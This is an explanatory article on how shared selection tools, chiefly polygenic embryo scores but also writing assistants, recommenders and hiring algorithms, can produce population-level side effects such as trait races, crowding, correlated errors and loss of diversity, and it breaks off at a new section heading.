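# Population-level side effects when many people choose with the same selection tool

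## What is a shared selection tool, and what counts as a side effect on the population?

A selection tool is a score, ranking or suggestion that people use to pick among options. Examples include the genetic scores that some parents buy for their embryos, writing assistants, product recommenders and the software that sorts job applications. When many people use the same tool, their choices can combine to produce effects that none of them intended. Researchers in genetics, economics and computer science study these effects and disagree about how large they are and how much they matter.

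Suppose a couple has ten embryos from in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize eggs in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb. A company reads the DNA of all ten and gives each a polygenic score, an imperfect prediction of a trait or disease risk that adds up many small genetic effects. The couple picks the embryo with the best score. Thousands of other couples independently buy the same score and follow the same rule.

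The thousands are still hypothetical, but the rest of this is already on sale. Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, has a model that projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points between the worst and best of ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026). Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, points out that one outside analysis put the edge over an average embryo nearer 5 points. The smaller figure is the one that matters to the couple, because without a score they would, on average, have had an average embryo.

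Parents want a healthy child, or a clever one, but nobody can measure either trait in an embryo. Orchid, another seller of embryo tests, says its laboratory works with five or six cells. So the tool measures something else that tends to go along with what the parents want. Every selection tool scores the options by a measurable stand-in in this way, and the user takes the top option.

The stand-in can be several steps removed from what parents want. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes how two more embryo-selection companies, Genomic Prediction and Herasight, each combine many disease risks into a single index. Parents who follow such an index are using DNA as a stand-in for disease, and risk of disease as a stand-in for health. They also accept the company's weights for how much each disease reduces the length and quality of life, though most probably don't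 think about the weights. Al Majalla's *How much would you pay for a smarter baby?* describes Arthur Zey and Chase Popp, who had six embryos and wanted above all for their son to live a long life. Zey looked through Herasight's results and concluded that "it kind of seems like this one is better."

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms that share components. Embryo scores could fit the second part of this definition even with a dozen brands on the market, and customers may not realize it. Porneso's *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (2026) explains that the companies take their scores from studies that link DNA variants to traits. Most of those studies used European populations. In October 2025, Nucleus also released nine models with open weights, which others can download and run (Nucleus Genomics, *Genomics Goes Public*).

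Three other tools have the same structure. One is a writing assistant, which proposes anything from the end of a sentence to a whole essay. As a proxy for good writing, it uses text that its training made probable, including text that human raters liked. A busy user often keeps the first acceptable version.

A recommender ranks songs, films or products by how likely a person is to play, click on or buy them. The company can count clicks, but the person wants something worth their time or money. Millions of people can use the same recommender and get different lists because their histories differ.

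An algorithm that ranks job applicants might score each application by how closely it resembles those of past employees who did well. The employer then interviews the highest-ranked applicants. If someone applies to several employers, the same algorithm may rank them at each one.

The side effects of a shared selection tool depend partly on whether its users choose from the same options. Each couple ranks its own embryos, so two couples using the same score cannot pick the same embryo. Writers who use the same assistant get suggestions from the same source and can end up with the same sentence. Employers rank overlapping pools of applicants, so a low score can count against the same person at several employers.

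### From one user to a population

A tool's effect on one user is the difference between what that person got with the tool and what they would have got without it. Its effect on a population is a change in a statistic taken over everyone. Most of these population effects are changes in the average, the spread, or the correlation between users.

The population average changes by the average gain among those who follow the tool, multiplied by uptake, which is the share of the population that uses the tool and follows it. If one child in ten came from an embryo chosen by its score, and each gained 5 IQ points, the generation's average would rise by half a point. The same calculation applies to any other trait that selecting on the score changes without anyone noticing.

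Spread is how much the members of a population differ from one another. For heights or test results, the usual measure is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average. For things that are not numbers, the number of different kinds is often enough. Suppose thirty pupils would write essays on twenty-two different subjects on their own, but on nine with a shared assistant. The class would then cover thirteen fewer subjects, even though every essay may be better than the one it replaced.

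Correlation between users is the degree to which one user's mistake makes another's more likely. Suppose twenty employers each wrongly reject one good applicant in ten. If their mistakes are independent, a good applicant who applies to all twenty is wrongly rejected by two on average, and the chance of being rejected by all twenty is one in a hundred billion billion. If all twenty instead use the same algorithm, with the same error rate, one good applicant in ten is rejected by every employer and the rest by none, though the average is still two. No employer could detect the difference from its own records, because each rejects one good applicant in ten either way.

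Spread and correlation describe a group of users and are undefined for a single user. A trial can therefore find that people given a tool are better off than people without it, without measuring either statistic.

A side effect on the population is a change in one of these statistics that the users did not aim for and that would be smaller or absent if the same people had chosen without a common tool. A rise in average IQ doesn't qualify if the parents were selecting for IQ. Side effects can also be beneficial. Al Majalla notes studies in which most genetic correlations between pairs of polygenic diseases were insignificant or positive. Where the correlation is positive, selecting against one disease also gives some protection against the other.

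The comparison with choosing *without* the tool matters too, because people were selecting long before they had scores. Delian Asparouhov of Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that has invested in Nucleus, makes this point in Al Majalla about the charge of eugenics: everyone who picks a partner is selecting genes, so by that standard the dating app Hinge is eugenics as well. As a reply to the charge it has some force. It does less to settle whether a shared score has collective effects. People who choose partners by their own lights want different things and make different mistakes, and a common score can take away some of that disagreement. (A dating app that suggests matches is, as it happens, a recommender.)

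### Four kinds of collective effect

A *shift in an untargeted trait* is a change in a trait that nobody chose, which happens because that trait is linked to what the tool selects for. For example, Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, says in Michigan Public's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) that parents who select for blue eyes might, for all anyone knows, also be selecting for some disease.

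*Loss of variety*, or homogenization, occurs when the things a population produces or chooses become more alike. If ten thousand job-seekers ask the same assistant for a cover letter, recruiters may read ten thousand very similar letters.

A *correlated error* is a mistake made by a shared tool and repeated by many of its users. For example, a ranking algorithm might misread a two-year gap in a work history, and every employer that follows its ranking would then pass over the same capable person.

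A *race for relative advantage* begins when many people use a tool to get ahead on a positional trait, one whose benefit depends on having more of it than other people. In a 2023 survey cited by Al Majalla, 43% of IVF participants said they would screen embryos to improve a child's chance of entering an elite university if the screening were safe and free. If they all did so, the number of university places would stay the same.

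The race differs from the other three because the average may rise as everybody intended without producing the expected benefit. It can also draw in people who would rather stay out. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, argues that embryo-screening startups pressure parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life.

### How widely people use these tools in late 2026

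Companies have sold polygenic embryo screening since 2019, when Genomic Prediction released the first commercial test (D'Agostino, 2026, *Optimized Offspring*). Companies now test for more conditions and traits. Nucleus screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predicts looks and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026).

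| Company | What it scores | Price | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orchid | Health risks only | $2,500 per embryo | Orchid, Michigan Public |
| Nucleus Genomics | Health risks, IQ, height, BMI, eye and hair color, baldness, acne, left-handedness | About $6,000 for up to 20 embryos; about $40,000 for a plan that includes IVF | Komando, D'Agostino, Michigan Public |
| Herasight | Health risks, IQ, height, BMI, longevity | Up to $50,000 | Al Majalla, Michigan Public |

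At Orchid's price, the couple with ten embryos would pay $25,000, on top of $15,000 or more for a cycle of IVF. Few couples have that many embryos. Porneso puts the useful minimum at about five, because siblings share roughly half their DNA and a smaller batch varies too little for a ranking to be useful. The service is therefore a poor fit for infertile couples, who are the people who need IVF.

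Few people have used embryo screening so far. In May 2026, Michigan Public reported the companies' own count as thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, and at most some hundreds of babies. Al Majalla reports 100,000 American IVF babies for 2024, or 2.8% of the total, which implies about 3.6 million births. If screening had produced 500 children, a generous assumption, all in one year and each 5 IQ points above what the parents would otherwise have had, the average for that year's births would rise by less than a thousandth of a point. If every IVF baby in the country came from a scored embryo, with the same gain, the average would rise by 0.14 of a point. For embryos, this arithmetic is the plainest reason to think that worry about the population is premature.

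Uptake could change. Al Majalla reports that nearly three-quarters of Americans say they would use polygenic screening if they were already going through IVF. David Sable, an investor and former fertility doctor, expects the fertility market to grow more than tenfold if IVF becomes much more widely available. Some countries limit uptake by law. Britain, for example, forbids screening embryos for polygenic conditions or for traits such as height.

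Much of the medical profession does too. On December 8, 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), the professional body for American fertility medicine, published a joint report of its ethics and practice committees. ASRM (2025) announced that the technology is not ready for clinical practice and that clinics should not offer it for now except in research supervised by an ethics board. *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) gives the reasons. The scores account for only 5 to 10% of clinical variation and rest mostly on data from adults of Western European origin. Relative risks can also make screening look more effective than it is. Screening might cut the risk of type 1 diabetes by 35%, but the disease is so rare that the absolute reduction is 0.12 percentage points.

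Most of the opinion is about what a patient can expect, but two of its warnings go beyond the individual patient. The first is that selecting for one trait may alter another, because a single genetic variant can affect more than one trait (pleiotropy). The second is that selecting against disease risk could inadvertently limit genetic diversity. ASRM raises both as possibilities and quantifies neither. It rejects outright the selection of traits such as height and intelligence, as outside the scope of reproductive medicine.

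The companies still sell their tests and dispute the science. Herasight says it checks its scores on siblings to make sure they still predict within a family. According to Al Majalla, it claims that when both parents have type 2 diabetes and ten embryos to test, it can cut the child's risk by 12 to 20 percentage points, from a baseline of 40 to 60%. That absolute benefit is much larger than the one in ASRM's example, but the two figures don't conflict, because the disease is far more common and the couple's baseline risk is unusually high. In September 2026 the advertising industry's watchdog told Nucleus to change ads suggesting that it could accurately pick the embryo with the highest IQ, Komando reports.

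AI assistants are at the other end of the scale. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026 and announced in August that it had passed one billion active users (CTV News, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*). In its September *DevDay 2026 Recap*, the company reported 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one person in seven worldwide. The number who follow ChatGPT's writing suggestions must be lower, because many people use it for other things and those who do write with it may change what it gives them.

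## When do choices that are good for each person add up to harm for everyone?

Individual gains add up without wider harm when each choice leaves one person better off, affects nobody else, and is worth the same to that person however many others make it. If a thousand couples each spare a child a serious disease, a thousand children are healthier, even if all the couples used the same score. Other people may also benefit. *Heritable polygenic editing*, a paper about altering the DNA of embryos rather than choosing among them, mentions that carrier screening in Cyprus made the blood disease beta-thalassaemia rarer and left more resources for the remaining patients.

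So a shared tool is harmless as long as those assumptions hold. They fail if an option becomes less valuable as more people take it, or if some of the harm it does falls on someone else. A choice can also be a mistake for the person who makes it, and many such mistakes add up to a large harm even if no one's choice affects anyone else.

### The genetic supermarket

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "genetic supermarket" in which parents order the traits they want for their children, within certain moral limits. He liked the idea because no central authority would decide what future people should be like. In *Stocking the Genetic Supermarket*, Gyngell and Douglas (2014) asked what happens if all parents choose sensibly. They define a collective action problem broadly, as any case in which rational people acting in isolation together have a negative effect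 on wider society. They intend their cases to meet a stricter test as well, under which no couple could expect to make its own child better off by choosing differently, yet all the children could expect to be better off if every couple did.

Height is the familiar example. Tall people earn more, even at the same level of education, and are more likely to have a long-term partner. But height is largely a positional trait. If every child grew ten centimeters taller, their ranks would stay the same, and everyone would pay for bigger buildings and vehicles, more food and more fuel.

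Suppose, using invented numbers, that selecting for height lowers a family's welfare by 1, having a child taller than the rest raises it by 3, and having a child shorter than the rest lowers it by 3. If nobody selects, every couple stays at 0. A couple that selects alone ends up at +2, and a couple that doesn't select while the others do ends up at −3. Each couple is therefore better off selecting whatever the others do, but if everyone selects, they all end up at −1.

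Gyngell and Douglas concede that the race for height might be fairly small in practice. Once health and income are accounted for, height is associated with greater wellbeing only in men, so parents of girls have less reason to select for height. The race would also end at some point, because very tall people have more heart trouble and can find it hard to attract a partner, and at some height these drawbacks outweigh any advantage of being taller than others.

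Few traits are as positional as height. *Great minds think different* (Anomaly, Gyngell and Savulescu, 2019) treats general intelligence as an all-purpose good, because more intelligent people tend to be healthier, live longer and cooperate better. If intelligence causes these benefits, some of them would remain even if every child became more intelligent.

One variant of the DARC gene protects against malaria but makes people more susceptible to HIV. Gyngell and Douglas imagine a population in which 5% get HIV and 3% get malaria, and HIV is at least as bad. Each couple does best to choose the other variant, which protects against HIV. But if every couple does, the whole population is susceptible to malaria, and it can spread. A severe epidemic also harms people who stay healthy, because they can't count on essential goods and services when so many others are ill at once.

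This example fails the stricter test, though, because once malaria has become common, a couple could do better for its own child by choosing the other version. The parents choose the worse version because they rely on old figures.

### Races and crowding

In a race, each person would make the same choice even after learning what everyone else was doing. Crowding differs because an option gets worse as more people take it, so a person who knew what the others were doing would choose differently.

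A tool can cause crowding while giving each user correct advice. In an invented population, each person carries one of two immune variants, A or B. Each carrier of A suffers harm equal to 9 times A's share of the population, because the diseases that exploit A spread more easily when more people have it. Each carrier of B suffers harm equal to 10 times B's share. The population is evenly split at first, so the harm is 4.5 for each carrier of A and 5 for each carrier of B. A tool trained on these data recommends A, which is the right choice for any single couple. The table shows what happens as more people follow the tool, if everyone who ignores it stays evenly split.

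| Uptake | Share with A | Cost to a carrier of A | Cost to a carrier of B | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 50% | 4.50 | 5.00 | 4.75 |
| 5% | 52.5% | 4.73 | 4.75 | 4.74 |
| 10% | 55% | 4.95 | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| 50% | 75% | 6.75 | 2.50 | 5.69 |
| 100% | 100% | 9.00 | (no carriers) | 9.00 |

If everyone follows the tool, each person bears a burden of 9. At the best mix, in which 10 people in 19 carry A, the average burden is about 4.74. The first few users reduce the average slightly, but once more than about 10% of people use the tool, the average is higher than it was without the tool.

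Current information prevents the crowding in this example. Couples who could see the shares of A and B change would stop choosing A once it became worse than B, which happens exactly at the best mix. The same information wouldn't solve the problem with height, because couples competing over height lose out even when they know what all the others are doing.

For embryos, though, current information is hard to get because the harms appear years after the choice. Suppose the tool is updated only once per generation. After a generation in which everyone has A, the data show that A causes a harm of 9 and that B would cause almost none. The tool then recommends B to everyone, and each member of the next generation suffers a harm of 10.

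Whether the remedy works also depends on how the harm from A and B changes with the number of people who have each. If B caused 9 units of harm to each carrier however many people had it, informed couples would keep choosing A until everyone had it, because A never causes more than 9. Everyone would then suffer 9 units of harm, although an even split would average 6.75. Each new carrier of A increases the harm to existing carriers, and a couple that cares only about its own child has no reason to consider that.

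Selecting for a trait can also work like a race when no parent is trying to get ahead. Anomaly and colleagues suppose that a world of highly compassionate people would be best for all, because it would have more trust and less violence. In that world, an unusually selfish child could live well off the goodwill of others. Parents who think only of their own child would then want that child to be a little less compassionate than average, even if they knew what every other couple had chosen.

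Biologists have tested part of the immune case in other species. Gibson and Nguyen (2020), in *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?*, combined 102 studies of natural and agricultural populations and found that genetic diversity does protect hosts, though the strength of the effect varied a good deal. However, *A Conceptual Disease Cycle Model* notes that their result for the size of epidemics, the outcome that matters most here, was not statistically significant. Gyngell and Douglas acknowledge that people also have vaccines and antibiotics, but add that antibiotic resistance could make inherited immunity more important again.

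### Errors that do not cancel

Uniformity may affect the spread of outcomes more than their average. According to *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model*, when hosts and parasites both have little genetic diversity, the parasites' success varies widely, because a host population is either mostly resistant or mostly susceptible. Shared tools can have a similar effect on human judgment.

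Suppose N people each estimate the same quantity. Each estimate has variance s², a measure of how widely it scatters, and any two people's errors have correlation r. The variance of the sum of their estimates is Ns² + N(N − 1)rs². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

s²[r + (1 − r)/N]

Only the second term shrinks as more people join. With 1,000 people and independent errors (r = 0), the variance of the average is 0.001s². With r = 0.3, it is about 0.30s², and increasing the group to a million people would hardly reduce it. Averaging over 1,000 people then reduces the variance about as much as averaging over 3.3 people with independent errors.

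A tool can improve every individual judgment and still make the crowd's judgment worse. Suppose people's estimates are uncorrelated and each has variance s². If the tool halves that variance but raises the correlation between estimates to 0.3, the average of 1,000 estimates has a variance of about 0.15s², or 150 times what it was. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) describes a contrast that makes this a practical concern: people's mistaken theories tend to scatter, so pooling their predictions can help, while earlier work suggests that language models give more homogeneous responses than human populations do.

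The formula matters only where something pools the judgments, such as a market price or a committee's vote. Where people act separately, like the twenty employers described earlier, correlation doesn't change the expected number of mistakes, but it can still change the total harm. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 1% chance of making a mistake that puts them in hospital, for an expected ten patients. If the mistakes are independent, a hospital that can treat 50 patients will practically never run out of room. If the mistake is fully shared, there is a 99% chance of no patients and a 1% chance of 1,000. Expected harm is greater in the shared case only because the hospital can't treat 1,000 patients at once.

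If each mistake did the same damage however many others occurred, the expected harm would be the same whether mistakes were correlated or independent. Correlation can even help when a single mistake is enough to cause the harm, such as when one employee's error lets an intruder into a company's network. If a thousand employees each have an independent 1% chance of making that error, a break-in is nearly certain. If they share a single 1% risk, so that either all of them make the error or none do, the chance of a break-in is only 1%.

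### Does a population need different minds?

In Gyngell and Douglas's third case, parents' choices could reduce variety in how people think. They expect parents to want different things for their children in most respects, which would preserve variety. But nearly all parents want a happy child, so many might select against a tendency to depression or in favor of extraversion. People prone to depression appear to have stronger analytic skills, and introverts may approach problems differently from extraverts. If groups need such differences to solve hard problems like climate change, a generation with fewer of these people could be worse at solving them.

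For that last step, the argument relies on research into group problem solving. The best-known result comes from Hong and Page (2004), *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. Their slogan is "diversity trumps ability," and their data come from computer simulations. The problem is a circle of 2,000 points with random values between 0 and 100, and the aim is to find a point with a high value. Each problem solver is a small search program with three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It tries its steps in turn, moves whenever the new point is higher, and stops when no step leads to a higher point. In a group, each member starts where the previous one stopped.

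With step lengths of up to 12, ten solvers chosen at random averaged 94.53 over 50 trials, while the ten with the best individual scores averaged 92.56. The best solvers resembled one another, so they tended to get stuck at the same points. With groups of twenty, the gap narrowed to less than one point.

Hong and Page also prove a theorem that assumes no solver ever makes a solution worse, no solver always finds the optimum, every solution short of the optimum can be improved by at least one solver, and one solver is the best. A large enough random group, with repeats allowed, will almost surely contain every kind of solver and so will always reach the optimum. A group made up of only the top performers from a much larger pool will instead consist entirely of copies of the single best solver, which sometimes fails.

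The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the Hong-Page theorem is false as stated, because it also requires that no two solutions have the same value, and that the corrected theorem is trivial. With six solvers, for example, it compares fifty random draws, which very probably include all six, with fifty copies of the best solver. Employers cannot choose from copies of one person. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, removed the copies and derived a theorem in which ability outweighs diversity, while accepting that diversity is one important factor among others.

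The simulation has held up better. Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated it with groups of nine in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), and the random group won in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. Thompson had credited randomness rather than diversity, because groups with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity did worse than a typical random group. Grim and colleagues found that the measure was flawed. Groups do better when their members have more different step lengths between them, and groups built to cover as many step lengths as possible beat random ones.

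Grim and colleagues' more damaging finding is that the best solvers on a completely random circle are merely the luckiest, because doing well on one problem doesn't predict doing well on the next. When they gave neighboring points similar values, skill began to carry over between problems, and groups of top performers did slightly better than random groups (0.760 to 0.756 in one setting). Random groups regained the lead when the solvers could use a wider range of step lengths. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes from another replication that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of whether or when it does.

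The result is still cited without these conditions. For example, *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) cites it as proof that diverse groups can be expected to outperform experts on difficult problems, as part of its argument for using groups of differing AI systems.

Evidence from real teams is weaker than the slogan suggests. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combined 2,638 results from 615 reports. Cognitive diversity had a correlation of 0.02 with team performance, which accounts for about 0.04% of the variation in performance. The link was somewhat more positive for complex tasks. However, most studies measured cognitive diversity by members' level of education or type of degree, which are poor proxies for how they approach a problem. The results were inconclusive for personality and intelligence, the traits that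 parents might select.

*Solitary movement style predicts collective foraging* (2026) also found no credible benefit from mixing different kinds of members, but its tasks were foraging and tracking, and it acknowledges that problem solving may be different.

None of this refutes Gyngell and Douglas, whose argument requires a weaker claim than "diversity trumps ability." When parents select for happiness rather than skill, the question is whether everyone else loses more from the reduced variety than the children gain in happiness. Neither the simulations nor the team studies measure that. Today's mix of personalities is also not necessarily the best one. Anomaly and colleagues point out that natural selection favored survival and reproduction in past environments, not wellbeing.

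It also matters who benefits when a trait becomes rare. If introverts became scarce and employers paid more for what they do well, parents would have a reason to select for introversion, and the problem would be crowding, which can correct itself. If the benefit of introverts' ideas went mostly to other people, parents would keep selecting extraverts even if they knew everyone else was too.

### Who bears the cost of an untargeted change?

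A shift in an untargeted trait can be large without being a collective harm. Suppose that selecting for one trait benefits a child by 5 units but raises the same child's risk of some other disease, a harm of 2 units. A thousand couples do this. The disease becomes more common, but each child is still better off by 3 units and would be just as well off if no other couple had selected. If the side effect did 7 units of harm instead, every couple would have made a mistake, and the total loss would be 2,000 units. Each child's loss would still come only from their own parents' choice, and telling couples about the side effect would be enough to stop those who want the best for their child.

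The harm becomes collective when its size depends on how many people have the trait, as with immune variants, or when it falls on other people. Suppose that, in the version where each child gains 3, each selection also makes other people worse off by 4, through infection or shared medical bills. Every couple still has reason to select, even when fully informed, but each choice now leaves the population worse off by 1. Pleiotropy alone therefore doesn't settle whether there is a collective problem. *Heritable polygenic editing* calls pleiotropy the norm in genetics, but also predicts that editing will have little effect on disease in the whole population as long as most births are natural.

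When the harm to others is spread thinly, no single couple does noticeable damage. Gyngell and Douglas compare this with a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a thousand people each press a button that makes no perceptible difference to a victim's pain, but together the presses amount to torture. Gyngell and Douglas use the case to argue that the state could in principle limit parents' choices, though they accept that the evidence may never be strong enough to justify a particular limit.

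Harm that comes much later raises a further puzzle, because selecting embryos changes who is born. If today's choices leave people exposed to a new disease in 200 years, its victims might never have existed had their ancestors chosen differently, so it is hard to say that those choices made anyone worse off. Gyngell and Douglas respond with another of Parfit's cases, in which a policy makes people slightly better off for a century and causes a catastrophe two centuries after that. Most people think a government should reject the policy, even if it also changes who will be alive when the catastrophe comes. And if an epidemic came sooner, some of its victims would already have been alive when the parents chose.

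## What else changes in a child when parents pick an embryo by its score?

A child picked for one trait will also differ, on average, in other traits that share some of the same genetic influences. The size of each difference depends on how much selection changes the chosen trait and how closely the two traits are linked genetically. With today's scores, the known side effects are mostly small for any one child, though not always small compared with the benefit.

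### From DNA to a ranked list of embryos

A score begins with a genome-wide association study. Researchers collect DNA from hundreds of thousands of adults, along with a measurement such as height or years of schooling. They test millions of places where people's DNA commonly differs, to see whether adults with one version (a variant) tend to be taller, or to have stayed in school longer, than adults with the other. So many tests are bound to produce some false alarms, so researchers treat a variant as established only if chance alone would produce such a strong result less than once in 20 million tests.

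Almost all genetic variants have tiny effects. Porneso estimates that a typical height-increasing variant adds 0.1 to 1 millimeter per copy. Personality follows the same pattern. In *Personality Genomics* (2025), Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues review studies with up to 1.14 million participants and conclude that many thousands of variants may matter for a single trait.

A polygenic score adds the effects together:

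score = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + …

Here b is the estimated effect of one copy of a variant, and x is the number of copies the embryo has (0, 1 or 2). A variant with an effect of half a millimeter per copy adds one millimeter to the height score of an embryo with two copies. The company calculates the sum for each embryo and sorts the results. Nucleus reads more than 7 million positions per embryo, according to Komando.

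Nobody needs to know what a variant does in the body to include it in a score. Porneso notes that almost all of these variants lie in stretches of DNA with no known function, so a company can't work out from the biology what else a variant will change and has to rely on association studies of other traits.

### Why scores predict less among siblings

An embryo gets half of each parent's DNA, so its expected score is midway between the parents' scores. *PEStimate* (Klausner, Revital and colleagues, 2026), a calculator for the results of embryo screening, splits each embryo's score into the parents' average, which all of a couple's embryos share, and a part that depends on which half of each parent's DNA the embryo happened to get. If people don't choose partners with similar scores, each part accounts for half the variance in the population. The standard deviation among a couple's embryos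 is therefore about 0.71 (√0.5) times the population's.

In *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021) tested the predicted variance in scores among embryos by simulating the embryos of "virtual couples" from real people's genomes. The simulated variance was about 4% lower than predicted for schizophrenia scores and 14% lower for Crohn's disease scores.

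Scores are also less accurate for comparing siblings than for comparing unrelated people, especially when they predict behavior. Parents with many variants linked to long schooling have often had a long education themselves, and they tend to raise children in homes that encourage it. Among unrelated people, the score therefore partly reflects differences between homes. A couple's embryos would all grow up in the same home, so this part of the score doesn't help parents choose between them. Emily Merchant, quoted by UC Davis, says the latest score for schooling explains about 15% of the variance among unrelated white Americans, about 5% among siblings, and almost none among people of color.

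### How much the chosen embryo gains

The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. For embryos, 1.54 × 0.71 = 1.09, so the best of ten has a score about 1.09 population standard deviations above its family's average. The trait itself moves less, because the score captures only part of what influences it. If R² is the share of the trait's variance that the score explains through the child's own genes, the expected gain is

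1.09 × R × the trait's standard deviation.

*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an essay that simulates these choices, gives an R² of 4.9% for the IQ score available when it appeared. That corresponds to an R of 0.22 and, with a standard deviation of 15 points, a gain of about 3.6 points. The essay estimates that even a perfect score of this type would explain only 14% of the variance, for a gain of about 6 points. Adding embryos helps little, since it takes about 1,000 to double the gain from ten.

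These figures assume that any embryo the parents choose will be born. Klausner and colleagues point out that many transfers fail, and that earlier models overestimated the benefit by ignoring this. Suppose each of the ten embryos has a 40% chance of leading to a birth, and the couple transfers them in order of score until one succeeds. The child's score is then the highest among the embryos that could have been born, an average of four. That score is about 0.96 standard deviations above the batch mean instead of 1.54, so the 3.6 points become about 2.3. Any side effects shrink in the same proportion.

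A 2021 calculation found that choosing by score adds less schooling when the choice is among one couple's embryos than when it is among unrelated people. Among ten unrelated people, the one with the highest score could expect 1.55 more years of schooling than one picked at random. Allowing for the different circumstances in which IVF children grow up reduces this to 1.36 years. For ten embryos from one couple of European ancestry, the gain is 0.53 years. The narrower spread among siblings would alone reduce the gain from 1.36 to about 0.96 years, and most of the remaining drop occurs because the score predicts schooling less well within families. For couples of African ancestry, the gain is 0.23 years.

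Any one child could end up far from the average. For the European-ancestry couple, the 95% range runs from 3.2 fewer years of schooling than a randomly chosen embryo would have had to 4.2 more. UC Davis reports that the study found no statistically significant difference, but this range shows how much individual children vary by chance, not that the average gain is zero. Even with much better scores, chance would still matter a lot. Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* explains that 95% of men's heights fall within a 12-inch range, and that a score explaining half the variation would narrow the range for a given man only to 8 inches. Parents could never notice a shift of a twentieth of a standard deviation in their own child, but it could be detected in the average of many thousands of children.

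If scores follow a bell curve, the average gap between the best and worst embryo is twice the average gain from picking the best embryo instead of a random one. If the 14.3-point gap that Nucleus advertises is such an average, the gain is about 7 points, which would require a score that explains about 19% of the variance in IQ. A gain near 5 points, as the outside analysis estimated, would require a score that explains about 9%.

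The claim could still be true even though 19% exceeds the 14% ceiling, because the ceiling covers only common variants and poor IQ tests can make it look lower than it is. *Embryo selection*, an older analysis, estimated that choosing among ten embryos could yield at most 9 points. It assumed that common variants explain 33% of the variance, a figure from studies that were not restricted to siblings.

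| Estimate | Score assumed | Gain over a random embryo, best of ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Embryo selection* | Best score in 2016 | About 3 IQ points |
| *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* | Explains 4.9% of variance | About 3.5 points |
| Outside analysis reported by Komando | Nucleus's 2026 model | Near 5 points |
| *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* | Perfect score, sibling estimate (14%) | About 6 points |
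| Half the range reported by Radar Digital | Nucleus's 2026 model | About 7 points |
| *Embryo selection* | Perfect score, population estimate (33%) | 9 points |

The University of Melbourne's *Want a tall, smart child?* puts the likely benefit at perhaps a few IQ points and 1 to 3 centimeters of height, and calls it vanishingly small.

### How far an untargeted trait moves

Imagine adding up everything a person's genes contribute to a trait. This total is the person's genetic value for the trait, and its standard deviation across the population is one genetic standard deviation. The genetic correlation between two traits is the correlation between their genetic values. If it is 0.3, people who are one genetic standard deviation above average on the first trait are, on average, 0.3 above average on the second. Selection on the first trait therefore moves the second by

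change in untargeted trait = genetic correlation × change in target,

with both changes in genetic standard deviations. Livestock breeders rely on the same relationship. *Genetic Evaluation Weight, Carcass and Stayability in Nellore Females*, a study of beef cattle, uses a longer version that includes each trait's heritability, the share of its variation due to genes, and gives the answer in the trait's own units.

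*Science fictions* collects genetic correlations for the two targets that ambitious parents are most likely to choose:

| Untargeted trait | Correlation with years of schooling | Correlation with IQ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autism | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.28 | Not given |
| Anorexia | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.10 | Not given |
| Conscientiousness | Positive | −0.25 |
| Extraversion | Positive | −0.10 |
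| Agreeableness | Positive | −0.10 |

Selecting for IQ would also slightly lower conscientiousness, which covers being organized, hardworking and responsible. Selecting on an IQ score that explains 4.9% of the variance, when a perfect one would explain 14%, raises the genetic value for IQ by 1.09 × √(4.9/14), or 0.64 genetic standard deviations. Multiplying by the genetic correlation of −0.25 gives a fall of 0.16 genetic standard deviations in conscientiousness. Schwaba and colleagues report that common variants explain about 10% of the variation in a typical personality trait, so one genetic standard deviation equals √0.10, or 0.32, of an ordinary one. The child therefore ends up about 0.05 ordinary standard deviations less conscientious. If conscientiousness had the same scale as IQ, the child would gain 3.6 points of IQ and lose 0.8 points of conscientiousness.

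For diseases, geneticists usually assume that everyone has some underlying level of risk, called liability, and that people whose liability exceeds a threshold become ill. Few people are far above the threshold, so a small shift in the average can considerably change the number of cases. In the 2021 calculation, choosing the best of ten embryos for schooling would raise the risk of bipolar disorder from 1.0% to 1.16%, or 16 more cases per 10,000 children. *Science fictions* arrives at a larger increase because it assumes a perfect score for schooling. The genetic value for bipolar disorder then rises by 1.09 × 0.28, or 0.31. Common variants explain about 20% of the variation in liability, so liability rises by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to raise a 1.0% risk to about 1.4%.

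The threshold can also make a small change look larger than it is. If bipolar disorder is one end of a spectrum, most of those extra cases would be people who would otherwise have had slightly milder symptoms. Likewise, a company can advertise a large cut in the risk of obesity when most of the children it counts as spared would be just under the cutoff.

### When selecting against one disease raises another

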